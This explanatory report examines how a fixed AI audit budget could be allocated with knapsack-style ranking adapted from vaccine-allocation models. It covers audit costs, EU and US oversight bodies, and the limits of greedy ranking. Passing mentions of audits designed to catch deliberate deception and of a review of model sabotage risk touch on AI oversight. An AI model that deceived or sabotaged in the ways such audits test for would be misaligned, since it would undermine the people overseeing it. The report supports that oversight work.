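# Allocating a Fixed Audit Budget Across Deployed AI Systems: The Knapsack Method and Its Limits

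## The allocation problem: many deployed systems and few auditors

An AI audit is an examination of a deployed AI system by people who are able to report its faults. Auditors read documents, interview staff, run tests and red-team the system, which means attacking it on purpose to find where it fails. Governments, AI developers and independent organisations carry out audits or pay for them, but there are far more systems worth examining than people qualified to examine them. The audit budget, meaning the fixed amount of auditor time or money available in one period, covers only some of these systems, so somebody has to decide which ones to audit.

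One proposal adapts a method from pandemic vaccine allocation. Whoever allocates the budget would score every system for the harm it might do, divide the value of auditing it by the cost of the audit, and fund audits from the highest ratio down until the budget runs out. Nobody appears to have published an application of this method to AI audits, so it still needs testing. The first step is to establish what auditors do, what they cost and who can decide where they go.

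### What auditors do and what they produce

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, gives the fullest description of the work. It defines auditors more strictly than most people do, as outsiders with deep access to non-public information who verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against standards. Auditing in that full sense did not yet exist when the paper was written in January 2026. Outsiders did test systems in a variety of ways, but mostly with the same access as ordinary customers.

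They propose four assurance levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks, sometimes a few months. The auditors reach several versions of a model through an API (the interface other software uses to send it requests) and can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous inputs and outputs. They run private tests for dangerous capabilities, do limited red-teaming, and interview key staff about who answers to whom. They accept most of the rest on the company's word. At the second level, they spend months, repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. The upper two levels would add years of continuous monitoring and, at the top, checks strong enough to catch deliberate deception.

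Audit results vary a good deal. At minimum, an audit produces a finding, which may be modest. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a three-week evaluation that finds no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A finding can also lead to a fix. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government testing bodies, found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them.

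Some auditors can also impose a restriction. On 2 August 2026, the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A private auditor has none of these powers and must rely on the developer or on publicity. Publicity is limited because the public report is often the least detailed product of an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and a summary to outsiders.

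These results go out of date quickly because developers change their products constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditing a system again takes more money from the budget.

### Models, systems and companies

The difference between a model and a system matters when listing what to audit, though people often speak of auditing "a model" when they mean a product. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, and a system is what somebody builds around it. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), chatbots, self-driving cars and AI agents consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and attackers target the weakest point, whichever layer it is in.

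The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. It may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but still help cause harm once a developer connects it to tools and lets it work through a long task alone. Strong controls can also keep the risk from a worrying model low. Enabling a new tool or relaxing a filter changes the system without changing the model. The European Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act also distinguishes systems from models. It treats an AI agent as a system subject to its own obligations, while the autonomy and tool use of the underlying model can help determine whether that model counts as a systemic risk.

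Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that auditors should judge the whole company. They worry about what they call portfolio blindness. A developer runs many models and systems at once, so auditors might confirm that the flagship product is well controlled but fail to examine a riskier internal tool with wider permissions.

This is awkward for any method that ranks systems, because a ranking needs a list of separate items, each with a cost and a value. If the danger lies in how a company puts its parts together, the most important item may not be on the list. The objection is a good reason not to treat one audit as a verdict on a developer, but it is a weaker argument against ranking itself. Auditors who assess the company as a whole still have to pick which of its systems to examine first. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect auditors at the second assurance level to sample,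 assuming that the sample is representative.

### How large is the shortage?

Deployed systems are hard to count, partly because there is no obvious cutoff for what to include. One developer may have several snapshots of the same model in use, along with smaller and cheaper versions, previews for business partners, variants tuned for particular customers, and internal tools. Other firms also build products on these models.

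Under one criterion in the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, regulators presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. If one in ten of those businesses built a product on the model, there would be a thousand such systems. One in ten is a guess, but even one in a hundred would mean a hundred systems for a single model.

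On the other side are the costs. Brundage and colleagues offer loose estimates, with what they call very high uncertainty:

| Assurance level | Duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

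Brundage and colleagues thought the third level very difficult when they wrote and the fourth infeasible, so the practical choice is between the first two. At those prices, $10 million buys 16 to 33 first-level audits or at most ten second-level ones. A first-level audit for each of the thousand hypothetical systems would cost $300–600 million. That total somewhat overstates the problem, because the estimates are for frontier developers and a shop's customer-service bot needs a simpler audit. Automation may also lower costs, although Brundage and colleagues expect that higher stakes could push spending back up.

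Audits are limited by staff as well as money. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) made an early estimate of how many people would be needed. They compared nine auditing regimes, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software, and scaled the staffing of the public bodies involved to the size of the US advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. They concluded that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU would need hundreds of auditing staff if the risks were as serious as in the most heavily supervised of those industries. They also assumed that a demanding audit could occupy as many as a dozen people on a single threat. Stein and colleagues called these figures a first, simplistic estimate, and they are now out of date. Because the method scales staff with the size of the industry, repeating it for a larger industry would give a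 larger number.

Actual staffing looks small by comparison. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has since advertised 40 new posts in two of the Office's units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Even if the Office reached 160 people and all of them were auditors, which they certainly would not be, teams of twelve could investigate only thirteen threats at a time across all the providers in the European market.

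National authorities are further behind. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that by March 2026 only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for market surveillance. The deadline was August 2025.

### Who decides what gets audited

The EU starts with a legal test. Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a general-purpose model, one that can serve many purposes, counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps), as the Commission explained in guidelines that PPC Land (2025) republished.

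When the Commission designates a model by decision, it uses a list of criteria. The first ones, given in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the training data, the computation used in training, and the kinds of input and output. Later criteria include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, business reach and the number of registered end-users.

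These criteria determine which providers have extra duties. They divide models into two classes but don't rank them, so the AI Office still has to choose where to look first. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Since then, it has chosen where to look in response to incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. He also described an open letter whose signatories complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check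 those declarations.

American practice depends more on consent. A June 2026 executive order set up what Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models, with the National Security Agency at its centre. The government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft had allowed 90. Under an arrangement like this, developers' release schedules largely determine what gets tested, and the newest model comes first even if an older system with more users would be a better use of the testers' time.

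In September 2026 six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. In early December they agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes their task as "to monitor model safety", which doesn't specify which models, or how many of the systems built on them.

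Some independent evaluators already work closely with developers by private agreement. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach their lowest assurance level. The contracts are usually confidential, and sometimes the public never learns who the evaluators were. Developers also have a large say in the timing and scope of the work and in what the evaluators may publish.

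### Whose budget is it?

The total audit capacity is misleading because most of it cannot be moved from one company to another. If OpenAI pays a firm to audit OpenAI, nobody can redirect those hours to Meta, even if Meta's systems look more worrying. The accord will probably increase the number of auditors, but it creates no common budget. An auditor working under one of its contracts has a much smaller allocation problem, which is to choose among one client's models and systems.

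Access also limits auditors. Even a team with money and free time cannot do a serious audit of a closed system until the developer lets it in. Because evaluators depend on companies' goodwill, and sometimes on their funding, they have a reason to avoid offending a firm they hope to audit again.

Conflicts of interest also limit who may audit whom. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in a company they audit. In other fields, regulators start to question an auditor's independence when one client pays more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An audit firm that worked only for the six accord signatories, and divided its work equally among them, would get about 17 percent of its fees from each.

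Auditors are also not interchangeable. Stein and colleagues expected governance audits to need compliance specialists, security audits to need security professionals, and adversarial tests of models to need both machine-learning engineers and experts in the relevant threat, such as biological weapons. Even specialisms that sound similar can involve different work. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning or conventional vulnerability analysis, which are routine stages of a cybersecurity exercise. An hour of one team's time is therefore a poor substitute for an hour of the other's, a difference that a budget in hours or dollars doesn't show.

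A few bodies can shift resources from one system to another. The AI Office is the clearest case, since it can direct its staff to any provider of general-purpose models in the EU and has the legal power to demand access. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, the Office alone oversees systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. When one company builds a high-risk product on another company's model, however, national authorities are largely responsible for enforcement. They could move their own staff between systems within their borders, but the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety regulation.

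The British and American testing institutes can also choose how to divide their staff time among the developers willing to cooperate. Stein and colleagues suggested something closer to a common budget, in which a public body would assign auditors from a pool according to their expertise, and public funds and industry fees would pay for the work. Brundage and colleagues dislike companies paying their own auditors and wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. As things stand, the companies being audited will pay the accord's auditors, at least at first.

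### The knapsack problem

A body that can move its budget faces a choice that resembles the knapsack problem, a standard problem in mathematics. A hiker has a knapsack that holds a limited weight and must choose which objects to pack, each with its own weight and usefulness, so that their total usefulness is as great as possible. In the audit version, the knapsack is the budget, an object's weight is the cost of one audit, and its usefulness is the harm that the audit can be expected to avert.

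Write *B* for the budget, *c<sub>i</sub>* for the cost of auditing system *i*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* for the value of that audit. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the system is chosen and 0 if not. The task is to choose the *x<sub>i</sub>* so as to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le B.$$

Suppose an auditor has a budget of $1.2 million and three systems to consider. Auditing a large chatbot costs $1 million and would avert 10 units of harm. Auditing each of two smaller systems costs $600,000 and would avert 7 units. The chatbot audit would avert the most harm of the three, but it leaves too little money for either of the others. The two smaller audits together would avert 14 units within the same budget. Anyone can check every combination of three systems by hand, but this is impractical for a few hundred, which is why a simple ranking rule is attractive.

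Splitting the budget among auditors gives each one a separate knapsack and a separate list of systems it may audit. If audit costs stay the same, the best selection under these restrictions can never avert more harm than the best selection from one pooled budget, and it will often avert less. No single auditor today would use a ranking of every deployed system in the world, but the AI Office could use a ranking of the providers under its supervision, and a developer's auditor could use a ranking of that developer's systems.

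The formula also needs a value for each audit before the audit takes place. The proposal estimates these values from vulnerability indicators, which are measured quantities, such as a benchmark score or the number of users, that help predict how much harm a system may cause. The EU's criteria for systemic risk are already a list of such indicators. Lawmakers wrote in a recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Whether the usual indicators meet this requirement is an empirical question.

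Spending an audit budget this way raises two questions. Can the cost and value of each audit be estimated separately and added up, as the method requires? And are the indicators good enough that ranking systems by them would direct auditors to those where an audit prevents the most harm?

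## The vaccine model from which the method comes

The audit proposal's scoring and fixed budget come from a model of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. In *A Multi-echelon Demand-driven Supply Chain Model for Proactive Optimal Control of Epidemics*, Jozani, Sageer and colleagues (2025) worked out how the country might have shared its vaccine among the 50 states and Washington, DC, and then among counties and pharmacies, during the six months from 13 December 2020. The model has two versions. The Gini version uses the Gini coefficient to limit inequality between counties. The coefficient is 0 when every county gets the same number of doses per person and rises towards 1 as the shares become more unequal. The knapsack version, which the audit proposal follows, instead gives each county a priority weight that depends on its vulnerability.

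### How a county gets its weight

The calculation starts with three numbers for each county. They are its score on the Social Vulnerability Index (a measure of social and economic disadvantage from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention), its infection rate at the start, and its population. These numbers have different units, so Jozani and colleagues turn each one into a z-score, which is the distance from the average counted in standard deviations:

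$$z = \frac{\text{county's value} - \text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

The standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. A county with a z-score of +1.5 for infection is therefore well above average, and a county with −1.5 is equally far below it. The next step combines the three z-scores into one composite score:

$$d = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + z_3^2}.$$

Dividing a county's composite by the sum of the composites of all counties in its state gives its share, ρ. The shares in each state add up to 1. The final weight also takes account of *A*, the state's access to healthcare:

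$$\delta = (1 - A)\,\rho.$$

Suppose a state has three counties with composite scores of 3, 2 and 1, so their shares are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If *A* is 0.4, their weights are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Worse access to healthcare would raise all three weights.

The knapsack part of the objective multiplies each county's weight by the doses it receives. Leaving aside a term for mass vaccination centres, it is

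$$\text{maximise } \sum_t \sum_j \Big[ \sum_{k \in j} \delta_k\, q_{k,t} + \lambda\, \nu_{j,t} \Big],$$

where *q<sub>k,t</sub>* is the number of doses that go to county *k* in period *t*, and *ν<sub>j,t</sub>* is the lowest number of doses per person in any county of state *j*. The number λ sets how much that minimum counts. Without it, the best way to divide a state's doses would be to fill the county with the highest weight to its capacity, then go to the next one down. This is the ranked list that the audit proposal has in mind. With λ, the plan also earns a reward for leaving no county with nothing.

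This formula does not divide weights by costs. Costs appear only in a separate limit on national spending, and this omission matters little when doses cost about the same. Audit prices differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the step that divides value by cost needs a justification other than the vaccine model.

The shares also don't show which state needs vaccine more. Texas has 254 counties and Delaware has three, so the average share is about 0.004 in Texas and 0.33 in Delaware, however badly off the people in either state are. Scoring AI systems within each developer in this way would create the same problem, because a product from a company with two systems would look far more urgent than one from a company with fifty.

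### A defect in the printed formula

The formula as printed squares each z-score, which removes its sign. A county with z-scores of +1.5 for social vulnerability, +1 for infection and 0 for population has a composite of √(2.25 + 1), or about 1.80. A county at −1.5, −1 and 0 is much less vulnerable and has much less infection, but its composite is also 1.80. A county that is average on all three measures scores 0, below both of them. The composite therefore measures how far a county is from average, in either direction.

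In the appendix, Jozani and colleagues instead divide each of a county's three values by the highest value in the state, so every value lies between 0 and 1 and none is negative. A county with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 then scores 1.30, and one with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.71, so the two are ranked correctly. They do not mention that this description conflicts with the one in the main text. Because the appendix explains how they prepared their data, the weights they used were probably free of the defect, but anyone who copied the formula from the main text would also copy the defect.

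In the appendix version, one very populous county pushes the population value of every other county in the state towards zero. The square root also favours a county that is extreme in one respect over a county that is moderately bad in all of them. For example, values of 1, 0 and 0 give 1.00, while three values of 0.5 give 0.87. A health official may want this, but somebody should choose it deliberately. The healthcare term is also unclear, because the appendix describes mixing access rankings with each state's population and infection rate but doesn't specify whether a higher infection rate raises or lowers the state's weight.

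### What the weights did not do

Solving the whole model at once is slow. One national run took 36,000 seconds, or ten hours, although a rescaled version finished in 863 seconds. Jozani and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. For each two-week period, one calculation sets the number of doses for each state, aiming for few infections and a high minimum of doses per person across states. Another calculation then divides each state's doses among its counties according to the weights. The split model needs about 12 seconds for the entire country. These are four of the runs:

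| Method | Weight on the minimum for each state | Time in seconds | Infections averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 100 | 36,000 | 1,864,978 |
| Split model | 1 | 12.4 | 1,689,105 |
| Split model | 1,000 | 12.9 | 2,296,215 |
| Split model | More than 1 million | 13.3 | 2,144,054 |

The actual number of infections was 23,380,197, so the split model averted between 7 and 10 percent of them, depending on the weights. These reductions rely on hindsight, because the model's infection rates come from cases that states later reported, and no official had those figures in December 2020. When Jozani and colleagues forecast the rates instead, the forecasts were more reliable over short periods and in stable regions.

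The county weights can have had almost no effect on the number of averted infections, because the model simulates the epidemic at the level of whole states. Each state has a number of people who are susceptible, vaccinated, infected or removed (recovered or dead), and new infections depend on those totals. Moving a thousand doses from the most vulnerable county in Ohio to the least vulnerable one would not change the modelled infections in Ohio. The division among counties could affect infections only indirectly, through delivery costs that use up the budget.

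Two results fit this reading very well. Jozani and colleagues also solved the national problem with a split form of the Gini version, which has no vulnerability weights. That solution ended with 21,083,982 infections, the same number as the best run of the knapsack version.

They compared the two versions more directly on 12 states in New England and the Middle Atlantic, with 57.6 million people. The knapsack version ended with 4,162,840 infections and the Gini version with 4,196,602, a difference of 0.8 percent. (One sentence in the paper swaps these totals, but its tables and its counts of averted infections show the correct order.) The split forms of the two versions differed by only 1,670 infections. The conclusion that the knapsack criterion "substantially outperforms" the Gini one is fair for speed, since the full knapsack version took 660 seconds and the full Gini version took 3,600,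 but the infection totals give it little support.

The minimum for each state had a much larger effect. Raising its weight from 1 to 1,000, with all else equal, prevented another 607,000 infections. A minimum only restricts a plan, so it cannot improve one that is already the best possible. It helped here because the split model plans one fortnight at a time and tends to send too much vaccine to whichever states look worst at that moment, an explanation that Jozani and colleagues also suggest. They found that lifting the caps on doses for individual states led to 1.3 million more infections, for the same reason. Audit planners could adopt a similar coverage floor, a minimum amount of audit effort guaranteed to every system or group of systems. This is a simple way to correct short-sighted planning, and an audit body that plans one period at a time may need it. How high to set the floor is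 a separate question, as the run with a weight of more than a million did slightly worse than the run with 1,000.

Two further assumptions keep the problem simple. The first is that nobody travels between states, although travel can make vaccination in one place worth more or less depending on what happens in another. The second is that a county's vulnerability weight stays the same however many doses it has already had, so the thousandth dose counts as much as the first.

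The model's own infection figures show how far that can be from the truth. With a budget of $1 billion, the plan delivered 27 million doses and 32.5 million people caught the disease. Raising the budget to $2.5 billion increased the doses to 83 million and cut infections by more than 10 million. An ample budget paid for another 58 million doses but prevented fewer than 1 million further infections, about a tenth as many per dose as the previous increase.

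### When vaccination does reduce to a knapsack

A sum of fixed values can still be a good approximation if there is little vaccine to give out. Penn and Donnelly (2023), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Vaccination Policies*, proved a version of this. Their model divides a population into groups, such as age groups, which infect one another at different rates. Let *H* be the total harm over the whole epidemic, counted in infections or deaths, let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the vaccine given to group *i*, and let ε be the total supply as a share of the population. Then

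$$H(w) = H(0) + \sum_i y_i w_i + o(\varepsilon).$$

Here *H*(0) is the harm without any vaccine, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the change in harm per unit of vaccine given to group *i*, which is negative or zero because vaccine does not increase harm. The last term is an error that shrinks faster than the supply does. Without it, the problem is a linear knapsack problem in which a dose given to group *i* has value −*y<sub>i</sub>*. Every dose uses the same amount of the supply, so all of a small supply should go to the group with the highest value.

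Two vaccinated people affect the value of each other's doses, because each is less likely to infect the other. When only a few people in the population get a dose, such pairs are rare, so an approximation that ignores them causes little error. In a population with a single group, the approximation was good even with enough vaccine for 10 percent of people. In an example with the age structure of the United Kingdom, it was also good at about 5 percent.

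The proof requires a measure of value, *y<sub>i</sub>*, that includes everyone whom a dose protects, directly or through others, until the epidemic is over. A group's vulnerability and infectiousness can both be poor guides to this value. When Penn and Donnelly assumed that the disease was equally deadly at every age, the best people to vaccinate in their British example were those aged 40 to 44. People aged 15 to 19 spread the disease most overall, but much of that was to each other. With death rates like those of COVID-19, the oldest group came first. People aged 55 to 59 were at greater risk than those aged 45 to 54, but vaccinating them did less good because they had less contact with people over 75, the group most likely to die.

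Penn and Donnelly also proved that a sufficiently small and vulnerable group should get vaccine first, whatever the other groups are like. They warn against generalizing this result to vaccinating everybody in order of vulnerability.

The small-supply result is encouraging for audits because, at frontier prices, $10 million would cover only 2 or 3 percent of a list of a thousand systems. But the supply has to be small in its effects as well as in number. One audit could lead a developer to repair a model that hundreds of products rely on, whereas one vaccine dose changes very little in a population of millions. Someone also has to estimate how much an audit would change total harm, including harm from systems that nobody audited, because the theorem doesn't justify using a vulnerability score as the value.

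With enough vaccine, protecting most of a highly infectious group may prevent the epidemic, even though the first few doses would do more good elsewhere. The best plan for a small supply is therefore not always the first stage of the best plan for a large one.

Rao and Brandeau (2022), in *Sequential allocation of vaccine to control an infectious disease*, calculate how much vaccine can be allocated before their approximation of the epidemic fails. The approximation extends the epidemic's current course in a straight line over a short period, so every dose given to a group prevents the same number of infections. With enough doses, the predicted number of infected people in the group falls below zero, so each group has a vaccination level above which the approximation fails. In an earlier study, they kept every allocation below the lowest of these levels. Under that limit, the allocation problem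 was a knapsack problem. In their example, which uses data from New York State in autumn 2020, the limit restricted vaccination to 16.5 percent of susceptible people for periods of up to 15 days and to 8.2 percent for periods of 30 days.

Past that limit, the problem is no longer a knapsack problem, because a dose has no value once its group has reached its own level. Rao and Brandeau proved that, in their approximation, the best plan is to vaccinate the highest-ranked group up to its level, then move to the next. This plan still follows the ranked list but caps the doses each group receives. The new bound covered at least 94.8 percent of susceptible people for the shorter periods and about 55 percent for the 30-day ones.

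The ranking depends on which outcome it is meant to prevent. If the aim is to minimise infections, the value of a dose is the rate at which susceptible people in the group are catching the disease from everyone around them. If the aim is to minimise deaths, that rate is multiplied by the group's death rate. In New York the two aims gave nearly opposite orders. Minimising infections put people aged 20 to 39 first and those over 65 last, while minimising deaths put those over 65 first and people under 20 last. An audit planner who writes "harm" into a formula has to make the same kind of choice, for instance between preventing many small harms and preventing a few very serious ones.

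Rao and Brandeau also recalculate the values at the start of every period from the current state of the epidemic. This changed the ranking for infections. If earlier rounds had used enough vaccine, people under 20 had overtaken those aged 20 to 39 by the third period, which a list drawn up at the beginning would have missed. The method can also set a minimum for each group, which is allocated before the rest of the vaccine is distributed by ranking.

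They checked their allocations against an exhaustive search with the exact equations, and the results never differed by more than 0.018 percent. Most disagreements occurred near the points where two groups were about to change places, so picking the wrong one made almost no difference to the result. The search used the same epidemic model, with four age groups and known infection rates, so the close match shows that the shortcut solves the model well but doesn't show how well the model describes New York.

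### Deaths averted per dose

The closest precedent for ranking audits by benefit per unit of budget concerns a different vaccine, the one against human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of cervical cancer. *Optimal human papillomavirus vaccination strategies in the context of vaccine supply constraints* (Prem, Cernuschi and colleagues, 2024) covers 100 countries that had not yet introduced HPV vaccination and could not all start at once because there was too little vaccine. For each country, Prem and colleagues calculated how many deaths from cervical cancer a programme would avert and how many doses it would need. They ranked the countries by deaths averted per dose and used a knapsack algorithm to choose the best combination for each year from 2020 to 2030.

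This resembles the audit problem in ways that the COVID-19 model doesn't. A country either gets enough doses to start its programme or waits until the next year, much as a system either gets an audit or doesn't. Countries need very different amounts of vaccine, so the cost of each item matters. The value is the number of deaths that vaccination would avert, not the number a country suffers.

Prem and colleagues compared the knapsack with two simpler rules. One prioritized countries by their death rates from cervical cancer, and the other by the Human Development Index, a measure of income, education and life expectancy. Serving the most developed countries first was worse under almost every vaccination strategy, because those countries usually have fewer deaths to prevent. The knapsack and the death-rate rule produced closer results. The choice of which girls to vaccinate made more difference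 than the order of countries. Under the best strategy, which gave two doses to 14-year-old girls and switched to 9-year-olds when supplies allowed, all three rules averted about 7 million deaths. The least effective strategies averted about 4.1 million.

That might well hold for audits, where the choice of tests could matter more than the choice of system. The comparison is weakened, though, because the vaccine model left out herd effects, the protection that vaccinated people give to others. This makes the value of one country's programme independent of another's, so the deaths averted can simply be added up. That simplification is tolerable for a slow-moving cancer in countries far apart, but less so for products that run on the same AI model, which are much more closely linked.

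### Sharing in proportion to vulnerability

A planner can also use vulnerability scores without ranking anything. Shayegh, Andreu-Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritizing COVID-19 vaccine allocation in resource poor settings*, proposed a rule they call the "3Vs", for vulnerability, vaccination and values. If *P<sub>i</sub>* is the number of unvaccinated people in area *i*, *V<sub>i</sub>* is the area's vulnerability score and *B* is the size of the batch, the area receives

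$$x_i = \frac{P_i V_i}{\sum_n P_n V_n}\, B.$$

Every area with unvaccinated, vulnerable people gets some doses. Experts choose and weigh the factors behind the score. After each batch, the planner updates each area's population and vulnerability.

The update alone may not change how doses are divided. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 unvaccinated people and have scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The rule treats them as having 600 and 300 vulnerable people, so it splits a batch of 300 doses into 200 and 100. The update assumes that every dose reached a vulnerable person, which leaves 400 and 200, so the next batch of 300 is also split into 200 and 100. The ratio stays at two to one until the districts run out of vulnerable people who can or will take the vaccine, unless somebody adds new data.

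Shayegh and colleagues tried the rule on about 1 million doses that Kenya had given out by October 2021. They estimated that 45 percent had gone to socially vulnerable people, and that their rule would have reached 550,000 more. This result also depends on every dose under the rule going to a vulnerable person. They did not estimate infections or deaths, and they left out vaccine hesitancy and the difficulty of reaching people.

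Proportional shares suit vaccines because half the doses still protect about half the people, but audits are harder to divide. A $10 million budget spread over a thousand systems averages $10,000 each. A system with ten times the average score would receive $100,000, a third of the lowest cost estimate for a first-level audit of a frontier developer. The shares would make more sense as chances in a lottery, with each winner getting a full audit.

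### From vaccines to audits

Most quantities in the vaccine model have some counterpart in auditing, but often nobody has measured it. The worst gaps are in the connections between items and in the records needed to check a prediction. Modellers could compare a vaccine plan with what happened because health officials regularly counted cases and deaths in each county, but auditors have no comparable count of the harm from each deployed system.

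| Vaccine quantity | Audit counterpart | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of doses, or money to deliver them | Audit budget | Well, where one body controls the budget |
| One dose | One hour of an auditor's time | Poorly: skills differ, and a few hours may find nothing |
| County, age group or country | Deployed system | Partly: systems change quickly and their boundaries are unclear |
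| Cost of a dose | Cost of an audit | Well, but audit costs vary far more |
| Social Vulnerability Index | Vulnerability indicators, such as benchmark scores or access to tools | Partly: their link to harm needs testing |
| Population | Number of users | Partly: an internal tool with few users can be dangerous |
| Infection rate at the start | Rate of reported incidents | Partly: it depends on who reports |
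| Access to healthcare | Ability to notice a fault and contain the damage | Partly: there is no standard measure |
| Willingness to take the vaccine | Developer's consent to an audit | Well, where audits are voluntary |
| Effectiveness of the vaccine | Chance that an audit finds a serious fault and someone fixes it | Partly: there is no equivalent of a vaccine trial |
| Deaths averted per dose | Harm averted per dollar of auditing | Well in principle, but the estimates are missing |
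| Minimum doses per person | Coverage floor | Well |
| Rates at which groups infect one another | **None** | Systems share models and data, but nobody has measured rates for the spread of faults |
| Equations for the course of the epidemic | **None** | No accepted model predicts total harm across systems |
| Case and death counts for each area | **None** | Incident reports are too patchy to check a ranking |

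## Ranking by value per unit of cost, and when it is close to optimal

The justification for dividing an audit's value by its cost comes from 1950s work on the knapsack problem, not from the COVID-19 model. Dantzig (1957), in *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems*, showed that ranking the hiker's items by value per pound gives the best possible load if the hiker can take part of an item. If the hiker has to take whole items, the ranking can give a worse load than the best one, sometimes much worse.

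An audit's value density is the ratio of its value to its cost, *v<sub>i</sub>*/*c<sub>i</sub>*. The planner sorts the systems once by value density, then works down from the highest, funding each audit that fits in the remaining budget. Computer scientists call this a greedy rule because the planner takes whatever looks best at each step and never reverses a choice.

### Three audits and fifty weeks

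*Dynamic Programming*, a set of lecture notes from Bowdoin College, has a small example that shows how the ranking fails. In an audit version of *Dynamic Programming*'s example, a team has 50 weeks and three systems it could examine:

| System | Value of the audit | Cost in weeks | Value per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring app | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Hiring tool | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Coding agent | 120 | 30 | 4 |

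Going down the list, the team audits the tutoring app and the hiring tool, which takes 30 weeks and gives a total value of 160. The coding agent needs another 30 weeks and only 20 are left, so the team stops. Auditing the hiring tool and the coding agent instead would have taken exactly 50 weeks and been worth 220. Following the ranking therefore loses 60 units of value, or 27 percent of the best possible total. The tutoring app has the highest value per week, but auditing it uses ten weeks that the coding agent needed.

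If the team could do part of an audit and get the same fraction of its value, it would spend its last 20 weeks on two-thirds of the coding agent's audit, gain 80 units, and finish with 240. No other plan can beat this. If the team spends a week on the coding agent while leaving some of the hiring tool's audit undone, it can move that week to the hiring tool, gaining 5 units and losing 4. The team can improve any plan that departs from the ranking by repeating such swaps until the plan matches the ranked one.

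The value of a real audit doesn't build up evenly. The auditors have to sign a contract, get access and learn how the system works before they find anything, so the first third of an audit may be worth nothing. Or the first few days of testing may turn up the worst faults. A planner who wants to choose how deeply to look can list a short audit and a long audit of the same system as two items and allow at most one of them. This is close to a multiple-choice knapsack problem. *Knapsack problems* (Cacchiani, Iori and colleagues, 2022) surveys this variant and many others. The first two assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed would fit this model well.

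### How much the ranking can lose

Even when audits can't be divided, the divisible version gives an upper limit on what a plan can be worth. Every plan made of whole audits is also allowed in the divisible version, so the best whole-audit plan can't be worth more than 240.

Let *G* be the value of the audits funded before the first one that doesn't fit. Let *v<sub>s</sub>* and *c<sub>s</sub>* be the value and cost of that first misfit, and let *R* be the budget left when the planner reaches it. Then

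$$G \;\le\; \text{best plan} \;\le\; G + \frac{R}{c_s}\, v_s \;<\; G + v_s.$$

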